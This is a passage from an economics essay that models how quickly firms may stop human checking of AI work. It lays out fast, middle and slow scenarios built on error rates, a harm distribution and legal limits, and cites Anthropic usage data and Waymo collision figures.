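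AI might spread faster than the earlier technologies in this history because it could help with its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but an AI system might write the software, retrain the staff and document the new procedures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that firms would find it far easier to adopt AI that works like a remote employee than to build their operations around earlier tools. New firms could start without human checks, so they would have none to remove. Anthropic's data also suggest that autonomy could increase quickly, since its agents seemed capable of more than users gave them.

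AI can make reorganisation cheaper, but managers, customers and regulators still have to consent, and AI can't fully replace months of real use as evidence about rare failures. New firms would still have to outgrow the old ones, which takes decades unless the new firms have a large cost advantage or others copy them. If checking accounts for 3% of a firm's costs, a rival that drops it gains only a small cost advantage.

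The slow case is therefore more convincing for the economy as a whole, at least for the next several years. But the fast case already describes much of programming, and it could extend to other work where errors are frequent enough to measure and minor enough to tolerate, such as sorting email or drafting routine reports.

### Three conditional scenarios

The rule c > pqL becomes a threshold model if harm, L, takes the place of farm size. As the error rate p falls, firms can stop checking tasks with a larger L. Suppose L follows the same log-logistic distribution as farm size, with shape g, while p falls at a continuous rate of m a year and c and q stay constant. The odds that AI work is unsupervised then grow at a continuous rate of gm a year.

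The scenarios below rest on four assumptions, none of them measured. They set g at 0.5, so a serious error in a task at the 90th percentile of harm costs about 6,600 times as much as one at the 10th. They also assume that 10% of AI work is unsupervised at the end of 2026, that firms drop each check as soon as it costs more than it saves, and that the mix of tasks doesn't change.

| Scenario | Yearly fall in the serious-error rate | Legal limit | Slope | Half of AI work unsupervised | 90% unsupervised |
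|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 75% | None | 0.69 | Early 2030 | 2033 |
| Middle | 50% | None | 0.35 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Slow | 30% | A person must approve the most harmful 40% of tasks | 0.18 | 2039 | Never |

In the slow scenario, the share stops at 60% in 2041. The middle scenario is not necessarily the most likely just because it lies between the others.

The dates depend heavily on the starting point. If 27% of AI work were already unsupervised, the most that Anthropic's sample allows, the middle scenario would reach 50% in late 2029 instead of 2033. If AI does a fifth of all work when half of its work is unsupervised, unsupervised AI does a tenth of all work. If AI keeps moving into new and riskier tasks, supervised work will keep growing too, and all these dates will be too early.

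The least certain assumption is how quickly serious errors become rarer. Waymo's reported collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters of 2026 while its mileage rose by 18%, a drop of about 41% per mile. If that pace continued, it would be faster than in any of the scenarios, but the count includes every minor contact, and a change over one quarter is not enough to establish a trend.
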